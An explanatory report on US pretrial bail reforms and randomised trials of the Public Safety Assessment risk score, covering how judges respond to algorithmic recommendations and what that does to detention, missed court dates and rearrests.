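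Jelveh and Becker studied 179,117 cases from 2016 to 2018. They found that bail decisions changed abruptly eight months before the rule took effect, when the chief judge of the District Court wrote to judges and commissioners on 26 October 2016 with much the same instructions. Using regression discontinuity in time, they estimated that release on recognizance or an unsecured bond rose by 10.2 percentage points at that date. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from 0.7 to 19.6 points. But they found no such break at any of the 20 other dates they tested as a check, and a comparison with Virginia, which made no similar change, also suggested an increase. By the summer of 2017 the rise was about 20 points, although other influences are more likely to affect a comparison over so many months.

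Maryland's courts also began to sort defendants by risk more explicitly, without a statewide risk score. Orders to hold a defendant without bail rose from 6.5% of cases before the letter to 16.5% after the rule took effect. To see who received these orders, Jelveh and Becker trained their own statistical model, which the courts never saw, to predict violent rearrest. Before the reform, a defendant whose predicted risk was one standard deviation higher was about 1 percentage point more likely to be held without bail. Afterwards, the difference was about 5 points.

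A risk score might still have helped courts choose whom to release. Jelveh and Becker estimate that the felony defendants whom the reform freed had a 39% predicted chance of rearrest, while an equally large group of felony defendants still in jail had a predicted chance of only 18%. Most of this lower-risk group faced violent charges, which may be why courts kept them in jail, but most courts would not have known how low their predicted risk was.

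Jelveh and Becker conclude that Maryland's reform changed the form of detention without reducing it. Their simulation supports a milder conclusion. It predicts what would have happened after the reform to defendants who had been given money bail before it.

| Predicted decision after the reform | Share of defendants | Average days in jail before | Average days in jail after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 50.9% | 23 | 2 |
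| Money bail | 27.9% | 30 | 21 |
| Held without bail | 21.2% | 43 | 63 |

People held without bail stayed in jail longer, but this offset less than a third of the days that the others saved. The combined average stay for these defendants would have fallen from about 29 days to 20. The direct estimate for all defendants is a fall of 6 days by the summer of 2017, with a margin of error from a fall of 15 days to a rise of 3. So the reform may well have reduced time in jail, but the study could not measure precisely by how much.

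Missed court dates and rearrests did not detectably rise. Release rates rose more for white defendants (23 percentage points) than for Black defendants (16 points), largely because Black defendants more often faced felony or firearm charges and had higher predicted risk. The difference was not significant after Jelveh and Becker adjusted for such factors.

### Illinois: no cash bail, and a partial rebound

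Illinois went further and abolished cash bail in September 2023 through the Pretrial Fairness Act. Pretrial staff may still calculate risk scores there. But a judge can detain a defendant only if the prosecutor shows by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant is dangerous or likely to flee, and that no milder condition would be enough.

*Pretrial Detention and Supervision Under the PFA* (Olson, Stemen and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the law's first year, jail populations fell by 14% in Cook County (which includes Chicago) and other urban counties, and by 25% in rural counties. Most of the drop came in the first few months. By July 2025 the statewide number was still below its level before the law, but it had risen considerably from its low point, and Cook, Lake and Kane counties held more people awaiting trial than before.

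Part of the rebound may come from people who broke the terms of their release. The law makes it hard to detain someone at the start of a case but much easier later. For example, a missed hearing can lead to up to 30 days in jail, and a judge can revoke release over a violation even when the original charge would not have allowed detention. This explanation would fit the timing, since violations take time to build up, but Olson and colleagues were still checking it against court data.

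Supervision also grew. The number of people in jail or under supervision while awaiting trial was 17% higher in July 2025 than before the law. Olson and colleagues attribute the growth in supervision mainly to a new state agency that made it available in counties that had never offered it. These figures compare dates without a comparison group, so they can't show what Illinois's jail population would have been if the state had kept cash bail.

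### Philadelphia and Connecticut: limits on bail for minor charges

On 21 February 2018 Philadelphia's new district attorney, Larry Krasner, announced that his office would stop asking for cash bail in cases where the main charge was one of 25 lower-level offences. These cases made up nearly two-thirds of the city's total. The magistrates who set bail could still require money.

*Does Cash Bail Deter Misconduct?* (Ouss and Stevenson 2022) used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change among cases the policy covered with the change among cases it did not. For instance, if release on recognizance had risen by 13 percentage points in covered cases and 2 in the rest, the method would attribute 11 points to the policy and 2 to a general trend.

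Release without conditions rose by an estimated 11 points, but detention did not fall. The share of defendants who spent at least three nights in jail rose by an estimated 0.7 points, and the data rule out a fall of more than about 2 points. Most of those who benefited would have gone home anyway, after paying a deposit of $500 or less, accepting supervision or signing an unsecured bond. Magistrates set high bail about as often as before. In Kentucky, too, free release mostly replaced bail that people could already pay.

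Missed court dates rose in Kentucky, possibly because defendants no longer had money at stake. Ouss and Stevenson could test this explanation directly in Philadelphia because detention there stayed the same, and they found no sign that removing low bail led to more missed court dates or new charges. This makes the other explanations for Kentucky's rise more likely, though defendants in the two places may respond differently.

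In 2017, Connecticut passed a law ending cash bail for most misdemeanours, except in domestic violence cases and for defendants whom a judge considers a serious risk. Whiting (2026), in *9 years after bail reform, pretrial detention rates remain the same*, reports an analysis by the Vera Institute of Justice, a research and advocacy group. Connecticut held just under 4,000 people awaiting trial in an average month of 2016, 3,600 in 2019 and 3,500 in June 2026. The number fell by about 12% over the whole period but very little after 2019, while detention in Massachusetts fell by 16% between 2019 and 2025. Although the headline refers to rates, these figures are numbers of people, and without figures on arrests they don't show whether Connecticut's rate of detention changed.

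The law did not reach the people who fill most of Connecticut's jail beds. According to Whiting, the median bail there is $50,000, and 62% of people awaiting trial in jail stay for more than a month.

### Where judges could refuse, less changed

Philadelphia's policy advised magistrates, and detention did not change. New Jersey and Illinois restricted judges' options, and their jail populations fell by much more, at least at first. Ouss and Stevenson draw the same contrast with Kentucky's automatic release programme, which left judges no discretion and sharply reduced short stays. On this evidence, binding limits on cash bail reduce detention more than recommendations do, whether or not the recommendations come with a risk score.

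Maryland is a partial exception, because its first jump followed a letter that advised caution but created no new rule. But the letter came from the head of the commissioners' and judges' own court, who could expect them to listen. Philadelphia's prosecutor had no such authority over magistrates. New Jersey's law also did not ban money bail outright, but courts set it as a first condition of release only three times in 2017.

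A binding limit can still do little if it covers the wrong cases, as in Connecticut. Judges or prosecutors who lose one way of holding people also often turn to another. Maryland's courts issued more orders to hold people without bail. In California, according to Jelveh and Becker, judges who had to justify unaffordable bail made more formal findings in favour of detention, so detention did not decline statewide.

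New Jersey's shorter stays began to lengthen again within a year even though officers and judges had the PSA, and Kentucky's gains faded while its judges were receiving scores. In the federal courts, where judges have been able to detain defendants as dangerous since 1984, pretrial officers began using a risk tool in about 2010. Cohen and Austin reported in 2018 that release rates did not rise as the tool spread. Without a comparison group, that trend can't show that the tool had no effect, because release rates might have been lower without it.

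The case for binding limits has the same weakness as New Jersey's evidence for the PSA, since other factors could explain some of the results. The states that took options away from judges also hired supervisors, retrained court staff and made new rules for detention hearings. Their legislators may have acted because they, like judges and police, already wanted to jail fewer people.

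## Randomised trials of showing judges the score

The studies of Kentucky, New Jersey and the counties had to estimate what would have happened without a score. In a randomised trial, chance decides in which cases the judge sees one. Suppose court staff toss a coin for each of 2,000 defendants and show the judge a score only when it lands heads. The two groups will be about equally likely to reoffend, and alike in ways that no database records, such as whether a defendant has family in the courtroom. A change to the state's bail law halfway through would affect both groups. A difference between them that is too large to be due to chance must therefore come from showing the score.

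Researchers ran bail experiments long before the PSA existed. In their paper on Dane County, Imai and colleagues mention two that tested guidelines for judges: the Manhattan Bail Project, which began in 1961 and gave Kentucky its first points scale, and a Philadelphia experiment that Goldkamp and Gottfredson published in the mid-1980s. In 2015 the designer of Virginia's risk tool ran a trial across 29 pretrial agencies, so the trial was not independent. The Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School has since run the trials of the PSA. The foundation that paid for the PSA also provided part of the lab's funding, which makes the mostly disappointing results more credible.

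### Dane County: even and odd case numbers

In Dane County, a clerk numbered new cases in sequence. Staff worked out PSA scores for every case but printed them for the hearing only if the case number was even. The printout also had the decision-making framework's recommendation and the criminal history behind the scores. Only the clerk knew which number was coming next, so a prosecutor could not time a charge to get or avoid a score.

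The official at these hearings is a court commissioner, whom Imai and colleagues call the judge. The commissioner chooses between a signature bond, which requires no money up front, and cash bail. Wisconsin has no commercial bail agents, so a defendant given cash bail has to deposit the full amount.

The trial covered cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Imai and colleagues analysed the first year's cases, which involved 1,891 people, and counted only each person's first case. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024), a later analysis of the same trial that adds repeat arrests, explains why. A person has a second case only if police arrest him again, which can depend on the commissioner's first decision, and the score may have influenced that decision. People with second cases are therefore not a random selection of defendants.

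The table gives percentages calculated from the paper's counts.

| Outcome | Without the PSA (943 cases) | With the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8 | 74.4 |
| Cash bail up to $1,000 | 14.0 | 13.7 |
| Cash bail above $1,000 | 11.2 | 11.9 |
| Missed a court date | 29.3 | 29.7 |
| New arrest | 28.0 | 27.3 |
| New violent arrest | 5.2 | 6.3 |

All of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. But the rates of signature bonds were nearly identical because seeing the score made the commissioner a little more lenient with some defendants and a little harsher with others. When the PSA recommended a signature bond, the commissioner agreed in 85% of cases without the printout and 89% with it. When the PSA recommended cash bail, agreement rose from 43% to 52%.

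Imai and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores. Without the score, 79% of women and 74% of men received signature bonds, compared with 84% of women and 72% of men with it. Only 400 of the defendants were women, so this could easily be chance.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reported the final results after a two-year follow-up. Seeing the score again moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. For example, among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5, commissioners gave signature bonds to 45% when they saw the PSA and 58% when they did not. Bail of $500 or less made up most of the difference, rising from 19% to 30%.

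These changes in bail had no detectable effect on new arrests, which occurred in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it. Griffin and colleagues also found no significant difference in violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail before trial or their measures of racial fairness. The Dane County Community Justice Council told residents in its *2024 Year in Review* that the study found no harm either.

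Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. One is that the PSA did not predict risk well in Dane County. The share of people who missed court rose only slightly with the failure-to-appear score, whereas in Kentucky it had ranged from 6% to 30%. But the Dane figures cover everyone who spent at least a day out of jail. Commissioners set cash bail more often for people with high scores, so those people may have spent less time free and had fewer court dates to miss. The PSA may therefore have predicted better than these figures suggest.

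The other explanation is that bail itself made little difference. Griffin and colleagues estimated that only about 5% of defendants would miss court or be arrested again with a signature bond but not with, say, a low cash bail. The other 95% would behave the same way whatever the commissioner decided. If that is right, even a perfect forecast could not have improved public safety much through bail decisions in Dane County.

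### Whether the score made decisions more accurate

A score could improve decisions while changing few of them, if it led the commissioner to release safer people and set bail for riskier ones. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested this on slightly updated interim data in the October 2024 version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*. They counted two kinds of mistake. A mistaken release is a signature bond for someone who then misses court or has a new arrest. Unnecessary bail is cash bail for someone who would have attended court and had no new arrest if given a signature bond.

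Researchers can count mistaken releases, but the selective labels problem prevents them from counting unnecessary bail. Randomisation lets them work out how much unnecessary bail changed without knowing how much there was. The figures for new arrests in the first published interim data show how.

1. Without the PSA, about 22 of every 100 defendants had a signature bond and a new arrest, and about 52 had a signature bond and no new arrest.
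2. With the PSA, the figures were about 21 and 53.
3. Suppose that 72 of every 100 defendants would have no new arrest if they all had signature bonds. Nobody knows the true number, but it should be about the same in both groups because chance divided them.
4. Without the PSA, the commissioner therefore set unnecessary bail for 72 − 52 = 20 people, and with it for 72 − 53 = 19. If the true number were 80 instead of 72, these figures would be 28 and 27, and the difference would still be one.

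Both kinds of mistake fell by about one per 100 defendants, well within the range of chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues' own estimates, which adjust for defendants' characteristics, also show no significant change in either kind of mistake for missed court dates, new arrests or violent arrests.

They then compared the commissioner with the PSA acting alone. The PSA never set bail by itself in the trial, but staff had calculated its recommendation for every case, so researchers could see where it differed from the commissioner's decision. Where the two agreed, replacing the commissioner with the PSA would have changed nothing. There were two kinds of disagreement.

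In 20.7% of the cases without a printout, the PSA recommended cash bail but the commissioner gave a signature bond. Researchers have records of how these defendants behaved, so they know which of them would have faced unnecessary bail under the PSA.

In another 9.4%, the PSA recommended a signature bond but the commissioner set cash bail, so nobody knows how these defendants would have behaved with a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst results the PSA could have had that were consistent with the trial data. The true result must lie between them, apart from sampling error.

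Even with that uncertainty, following the PSA alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary bail than the commissioner's decisions did, especially for non-white defendants. Mistaken releases generally did not differ significantly between the two. When both kinds of mistake count equally, the PSA was significantly less accurate than the commissioner at predicting violent arrests. The paper is inconsistent about whether the PSA was also significantly less accurate at predicting missed court dates.

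The comparison depends on how bad each mistake is. Ben-Michael and colleagues score a set of decisions as

total cost = share of mistaken releases + *w* × share of unnecessary bail,

where *w* is the harm of one unnecessary bail decision relative to one mistaken release. For missed court dates, the commissioner clearly did better than the PSA if *w* was at least 1.63. For violent arrests the threshold was 0.35, so anyone who thinks that unnecessary bail is even about a third as bad as a release that ends in a violent arrest should prefer the commissioner. At lower values the data did not favour either, and the PSA did not clearly win at any value from 0.01 to 100.

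This result may be consistent with the New York simulation, in which an algorithm did far better than judges, because the two comparisons used different cut-offs. Kleinberg and colleagues let their algorithm jail only as many people as the judges had, or allow only as many missed court dates. Dane County's framework recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, while the commissioner set it for 25%. Following a tool with a harsher cut-off will lead to more unnecessary bail even if the tool ranks defendants fairly well. The result is therefore stronger evidence against following Dane County's framework automatically than against the PSA's ranking of defendants.

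Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the cases in which seeing the PSA would help the commissioner, and identified those with a violence flag and fairly high scores on both scales. Showing the score only in those cases would have prevented about one mistake per 100 defendants, compared with never showing it.

They also tested Llama 3, an open language model that Meta released in 2024. They told it to act as a Dane County judge, gave it the facts that go into the PSA for each defendant, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It set substantially more unnecessary bail than the commissioner did and was less accurate overall. Unlike the New York algorithm, it had not learned from the outcomes of past cases, and it did not see the police account of the arrest, which the commissioner did. The test covered only one model with a single set of instructions, so it is not much of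 a guide to how current models would do.

### Utah: more release without cash bail

The Utah trial (Imai and colleagues, June 2026) was about five times the size of the Dane County interim sample. It covered the first arrests of 9,855 people in Davis, Morgan, Utah and Weber counties. Judges there decide from a file containing the charges, the officer's sworn account of the arrest and any criminal records the judge looks up. For a random half of defendants, the file also contained the PSA. Defendants stayed in the same group for every later arrest, whereas in Dane County a new case could move a person to the other group.

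The table shows how often judges agreed with the PSA, as percentages of all cases in each group. "Release" here means the judge required no cash bail, whether or not the defendant left jail. The last row is 100% minus the sum of the other three.

| PSA recommendation | Judge's decision | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 13.3 | 18.0 |
| Release | Cash bail | 52.7 | 46.1 |
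| No release | Release | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| No release | Cash bail | 29.0 | 30.3 |

Judges released 18.3% of defendants when they were not shown the PSA and 23.6% when they were. This increase of 5.3 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance. Nearly all of it came from cases in which the PSA recommended release.

Judges still set cash bail in most cases where the PSA recommended release. They did so in about 80% of those cases when they weren't shown the PSA and about 72% when they were (both calculated from the table), or 52.7% and 46.1% of all cases.

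In Dane County, by contrast, the score did not change the overall rate of release without cash. The most likely reason is that Dane County's commissioner was already more lenient than the PSA, so the score had less room to increase release and more room to increase bail. Utah's judges were much harsher than the PSA, so moving towards its recommendations meant releasing more people. The format of the hearings may also have mattered, because a Utah judge hears nothing from the defendant or the lawyers and so has less information besides the printed recommendation.

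Imai and colleagues report the share of defendants with a new arrest within two years, separately for each combination of recommendation and decision. Combining those figures gives estimates of about 16% without the PSA and 17% with it. The difference could be due to chance, so the trial provides no clear evidence that the extra releases led to more arrests, though it can't rule out a small increase.

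Utah's results don't yet show whether the score reduced the jail population. As in Kentucky, many of the additional people judges released might otherwise have got out by paying bail. Utah State Courts' *Utah Public Safety Assessment Frequently Asked Questions* listed days in jail before trial among the outcomes to be measured in studies planned for five counties. But the main outcomes in the 2026 paper are new arrests, violent arrests and missed court dates.

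### High risk does not mean that bail would help

The Utah paper's main argument is that the PSA predicts how a defendant will behave if released without bail, but a judge considering bail also needs to know how the defendant would behave with it. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four types, described here in terms of new arrests.

| Type | New arrest if released without cash bail? | New arrest if given cash bail? |
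|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Backlash | No | Yes |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |

"Hopeless" means only that bail would not prevent the arrest. A backlash case might be a man who cannot pay bail, loses his job while in jail, and steals after he gets out.

A risk score adds together people who would have a new arrest only if released without bail (the preventable type) and people who would have one whatever the judge did (the hopeless type). Suppose that 30 of every 100 people in one group are hopeless, 20 of every 100 in another are preventable, and nobody else would have a new arrest. The first group has the higher risk score, so a judge guided by risk would set bail for that group first. But bail would prevent 20 arrests per 100 people in the second group and none in the first.

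In the simplest version of the paper's framework, a new arrest is equally bad whether or not the judge set bail. Setting bail is then worthwhile if

share preventable − share backlash > cost of bail,

where the cost of one bail decision is a fraction of the cost of one new arrest. The hopeless type drops out of this calculation, although it counts towards the risk score. Imai and colleagues also allow for regret, an extra cost when the judge sets bail for someone who would have caused no trouble without it.

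A defendant gets either bail or release, so nobody can observe his type. Imai and colleagues compare defendants with similar files who got different decisions. This works only if the researchers have all the information that influenced the judge. That assumption is more plausible in Utah than in most courts because the researchers had the same files as the judges, including the officers' accounts, which they converted into numbers with a language model. It could still fail if, for instance, a judge remembered a defendant from an earlier case.

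They used this method to ask whether judges made better decisions with the PSA or without it. The answer depended on how one values the outcomes. The more harm one attributes to cash bail, the wider the range of other values for which decisions with the PSA were better, largely because judges who saw the PSA set less cash bail. The trial therefore supports the PSA for people who think cash bail does a lot of harm, and supports it less for people who think the harm is slight. Imai and colleagues call a score that would take all four types into account a triage score, but they have not built one for courts to use.

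The Dane County estimate that about 5% of defendants respond to bail quantifies the same idea. It also fits Ouss and Stevenson's finding in Philadelphia that dropping low bail did not lead to more missed court dates or new charges. Both results concern bail amounts that many people can pay. They do not show that detention has no effect, since a person in jail cannot miss court or commit an offence outside.

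### Iowa: legislators cut the trials short

In January 2018 Polk County, Iowa, began a trial in which judges saw the PSA if the jail booking number was even. Linn County began one in July, assigning people by an identification number. The lab had planned two years of random assignment and two years of follow-up. In May 2018, Republican legislators passed a bill to end the PSA programme immediately. During the debate one of them, Gary Worthan, said he worried about the release of people accused of major crimes, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Pretrial Risk Assessments Continue; Research Effort Cut Short* (2018). Governor Kim Reynolds vetoed the immediate end but stopped the programme on 31 December.

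The foundation behind the PSA asked for a report anyway. *A Discussion of Ongoing Efforts to Evaluate the Public Safety Assessment* (Griffin, Greiner and colleagues, 2018) gave the figures with a warning not to rely on them. Judges agreed with the PSA in 58% of Polk County's cases and 83% of Linn County's. In Polk County, defendants whose judges saw the PSA spent 2.2 fewer days in jail on average, but 20.5% of them were arrested again, compared with 17.9% of the others. In Linn County both differences went the other way, and both could easily have been due to chance.

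The Polk County differences were statistically significant by the usual standard, before any correction for testing several outcomes at once. The larger problem is that the figures covered only cases that had already ended, typically the simpler ones. The foundation's first report on Kentucky had a similar truncation bias. A trial offers some protection because researchers cut off both groups on the same date, but not if the score affects how long cases last. Defendants at home have less reason to plead guilty quickly, so if the PSA led to more releases, the finished cases with a score would differ from those without one.

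Jerry Evans, who helped oversee the programme in Polk County, told Iowa Public Radio in June 2018 that more people were getting out before trial and that he had seen no spike in violent crime. In the early trial figures, defendants whose judges saw the PSA had slightly more arrests for violent crime, though there were only 52 such arrests in all. Neither source is reliable enough to settle the matter, and no full results from Iowa appear to have come out since.

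### A trial tests the printout, and a court adopts more than that

In both Dane County and Utah, the same officials decided cases with and without the score. A judge who has seen 200 PSA printouts may start to notice missed court dates and pending charges even without one. Decisions made without the score would then resemble those made with it, and the trial would understate the score's effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues cite evidence from Dane County that earlier cases did not influence later decisions in this way, but learning over many months would be hard to detect.

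Researchers could avoid this by randomly assigning judges, or whole courts, to use the score or not. But there are far fewer courts than cases, so one or two unusually strict courts on one side could distort the comparison. Virginia's trial had only 29 agencies.

Adopting a score also changes things that apply to every case, such as training and what court leaders expect. In Mecklenburg County, most of the increase in release came from magistrates who never saw a PSA. A trial there that randomly withheld the score from judges would probably have found, correctly, that the score had little effect, even though the county's use of money bail fell sharply. It would not have measured most of the reform's effect. Trials do make it harder to credit the score with everything that changed when a court adopted it.

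The trials also come from only a few places, with different release practices. Dane County's commissioner already gave signature bonds to three-quarters of defendants before seeing any score, while Utah's judges released fewer than one in five without cash bail. Utah's trial left out people whose out-of-state criminal records its software could not read. Courts that agree to a trial may also be more open to changing their practice than other courts.

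Neither trial had nearly enough cases to rule out small effects on crime. Griffin and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the lab was checking whether their two explanations for the Dane County result also held at its other sites, and would report the combined results to the county.

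## What judges do with the recommendation

Utah's judges still set cash bail in about 72% of the cases where the PSA in front of them recommended release. A recommendation keeps someone out of jail only if the judge would have chosen something harsher, the judge follows the advice, and the defendant would otherwise have stayed in jail. The effect on detention is the product of three shares:

fall in detention = share of cases where the advice is more lenient than the judge's own choice × share of those cases where the judge follows it × share of those defendants who would otherwise have stayed in jail

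In a hypothetical county that books 1,000 people, the tool recommends release without money for 400 people for whom the judge would have set bail. The judge follows the advice for 120 of them (30%). Of those 120, 84 would have paid and gone home anyway, and 36 (30%) would have stayed in jail. Detention falls by 3.6 percentage points, although the advice called for a different decision in 40% of cases.

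Because the shares multiply, one low share limits the result however high the others are. If judges in this county followed every recommendation, detention would fall by only 12 points, since most of the people spared bail could have paid it. Advice harsher than the judge's own choice increases detention if she follows it. If she also set bail, on the tool's advice, for 30 people she would have released, and 10 of them couldn't pay, the reduction in detention would shrink from 36 people to 26.

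### How often the advice differs

The choice of cut-offs largely determines how often the advice contradicts judges. In 2011, Kentucky's formula gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points. Officers told judges over the phone whether the total was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). From June, the law recommended release without money bail for everyone below 14.

The legislature's cut-off of 14 points produced a recommendation of no money bail in 90% of cases, but judges had been requiring no money in only 32%, according to Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, calculates that a cut-off of 4 points would have matched what judges already did. The formula ranks defendants in the same order with either cut-off, but by choosing 14, the legislature asked judges to be much more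 lenient. Dane County's table, by contrast, was more lenient than the commissioner in only about 9% of cases.

### The same risk score, with new advice

Most courts introduce a risk score and a recommendation together, so researchers can't tell which one judges respond to. Kentucky introduced them separately. Officers calculated risk levels the same way from March 2011 to June 2013, but recommendations began only in June 2011 and never covered high-risk defendants.

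Albright used about 131,000 first bail decisions from this period and left out offences covered by the law's citation rule, a rule that could distort Stevenson's estimate. After the law took effect, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points more for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants than for high-risk ones, a difference equal to about half the earlier rate of 31%.

Albright also compared defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it, who were nearly identical in risk.

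1. After the law, defendants just below 14 points got release without money 12.7 points more often than those just above.
2. Part of that gap had nothing to do with the advice. Judges heard "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other, and people just above the cut-off more often had felony convictions. Before the law, when neither group had a recommendation, the gap was already 6.5 points.
3. The difference, 6.2 points, is the estimated effect of the advice. Only 16% of defendants with 14 points got release without money, so this was an increase of about 40%.

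The law also made judges consider the risk level, which some might have ignored before, so part of the 6.2 points could come from new information. Albright checked this at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the advice does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges already used the label in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% puts the recommendation's effect between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or 30% to 40%.

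These estimates are imprecise because the period before the law lasted less than three months. In a further check, release without money rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, among people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, even though a judge doesn't need a label to see that they are low risk. The law's cap on misdemeanour bail may have contributed to that rise, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between people who scored 13 points and those who scored 14.

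Judges had been requiring money from 69% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. A 15-point rise in decisions not to require it means that the new advice clearly mattered, but judges followed it in only a little over a fifth of the cases where it contradicted their previous practice.

### Advice as protection from blame

Judges already had the risk levels, so if a recommendation only conveyed information, it should have changed nothing. Albright proposes that it also changed what a mistake costs the judge. In Albright's model, a judge sets money bail when

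cost of detaining someone ÷ cost of misconduct after release < chance of misconduct ÷ chance that bail leads to detention

Suppose a judge thinks that misconduct by someone she released would be ten times as bad for her as detaining someone, and that half the people for whom she sets bail can't pay. She will set bail whenever the chance of misconduct is above 5%. If the legislature then recommends release, she can share the blame for any misconduct, so it becomes only five times as bad for her and her threshold rises to 10%. A defendant with an 8% risk is now released without bail, although nobody has changed their estimate of his risk.

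The results fit this account, but judges may instead have simply obeyed a new statute or taken the easier path, though overriding the recommendation required only a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk". Albright's direct evidence about blame is anecdotal. For instance, judges in New York City routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

Protection from blame can also lead to more jailing. In McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), a theoretical paper, a recommendation becomes a default, and departing from it has a downside for the judge, who may therefore be reluctant to release someone the tool rates high risk. Albright gives the example of Milwaukee's district attorney. After a man given low bail went on to kill, there were calls to remove the district attorney, partly because the low bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.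 Dane County's commissioner also agreed with recommendations of cash bail more often after seeing them. A court that wants fewer people in jail therefore has to be careful about which recommendations it shows judges.

### Most overrides made decisions less accurate

Persuading judges to follow a tool more often improves their decisions only if the tool's recommendations are better than the decisions judges make when they override it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this in a large mid-Atlantic city, using 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's formula recommended detention for the 16% of defendants with the highest new-arrest scores and release for everyone else.

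Judges departed from 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. The harsh and lenient overrides nearly cancelled out, so 83% of defendants got out of jail, about as many as the formula recommended releasing. Overrides in this city therefore changed who was in jail much more than how many people were. The study counts defendants who couldn't pay bail as detained, so in some harsh overrides the judge may have expected the defendant to pay.

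A judge may override the recommendation because she wants to release more or fewer people, or because she disagrees about who is risky. To isolate the second reason, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the formula at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, they asked how the 80 with the lowest scores would have behaved if released.

Some of those 80 were in jail, which raises the selective labels problem again. The Kleinberg team dealt with it by starting from lenient judges' decisions. Angelova and colleagues instead compared all the judges, who handled similar cases because the court rotated them through shifts. For defendants below a given score, some judges released nearly everyone and others released fewer. The researchers fitted a line through the judges' release and misconduct rates, then extended it to a release rate of 100% to estimate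 how often the whole group would have missed court or been arrested again if released.

One study found that 90% of the judges it examined did worse than the formula. At the judges' existing release rates, overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 300 incidents a year. The other 10% of judges did better than the formula.

Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random. Of the people released, 15.9% missed court or had a new arrest, but they estimate that only 14.7% would have done so if the city had released everyone. Taken literally, this means judges jailed people who were safer than those they released. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of 1 point, so the difference could be due to chance. Releasing everyone would also have raised the number of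 incidents from about 13 to about 15 per 100 defendants, despite the lower rate among released people.

The 90% figure is more robust. It was 87% when the researchers relied less on extrapolation, and the results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests. Stevenson's objection to the New York simulation was that judges might have aims other than preventing misconduct. That objection is weaker here because the law in this city forbids judges to consider anything else at this stage, though some may have done so anyway.

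In Dane County, by contrast, the commissioner did better than the PSA. One reason is that the county's framework recommended bail more often than she set it. The hearings may matter too, because she could listen to lawyers on both sides. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and prosecutors almost never attended.

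### What the better judges knew

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into those very likely to do worse than the formula and the rest. The two groups overrode the formula about equally often, and for defendants with similar records. A career in law enforcement was the only characteristic that predicted which group a judge was in, and years of experience didn't. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

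The groups differed in how they used information that the formula lacked. The weaker judges were more reluctant than the better judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact was a particularly good predictor of misconduct. They were also more willing to release people about whom a pretrial officer had noted a particular danger, although such a note was a good predictor.

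The weaker judges set money bail about 10 percentage points more often for defendants with the same score. The better judges more often ordered supervision or drug or alcohol treatment. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford, none of which the PSA includes.

Weaker judges also reacted more to shocking cases. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a homicide or another serious violent felony, they lowered their release rate for unrelated defendants by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. The better judges showed no such drop. Misconduct among the people released hardly changed, so the extra caution did little to improve safety.

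### Releasing people without asking a judge

Between 2013 and 2017 Kentucky removed the judge from some minor cases. Under its Administrative Release programme, defendants automatically went home on recognizance if they were charged only with certain non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours and their two PSA scores added up to less than 8. About 21% of cases qualified. The man arrested for shoplifting, whose scores add up to 9, would still have gone to a judge.

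*No Money Bail, No Problems* (Albright, 2025) compared eligible and ineligible defendants in 99 counties before and after each county joined. The table shows the effects on eligible defendants.

| Outcome | Before the programme | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Release on recognizance | 19.8% | +50.5 points |
| Money bail | 32.9% | −20.6 points |
| Out of jail within a day | 76% | +13.7 points |
| Total hours in detention | – | −43% |
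| Missed court date | – | +3.3 points |
| Pretrial rearrest | – | +0.7 points (not significant) |

The programme eliminated nearly two-thirds of money bail for these defendants, a far larger share than the 2011 advice did. Some money bail still appears in the results partly because Albright's data don't perfectly identify who was eligible.

Of the defendants who no longer had to pay bail, 47% got out within a day who otherwise would not have, even though bail was typically only a few hundred dollars. People who would have received an unsecured bond also got out sooner, because nobody had to reach a judge first.

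The table compares the automatic programme and the 2011 advice with the Utah trial on the three shares from the start of this section. The figures are approximate and come from different groups of defendants. The last column shows release within three days for the 2011 advice and within one day for the automatic programme.

| Reform | Judge's usual choice harsher than the advice or rule | Decision changed in those cases | Would otherwise have stayed in jail |
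|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky's advice, 2011 | 62% | 22% | 31% |
| Utah's PSA trial | 53% | 13% | not measured |
| Kentucky's automatic release, eligible defendants only | 33% | 63% | 47% |

For the 2011 advice, multiplying the shares gives a fall in detention of about 4 points. This matches the change Stevenson found, but partly because the 31% comes from her figures. For automatic release, multiplying them gives a fall of about 10 points, and quicker release accounts for most of the remaining 4 points.

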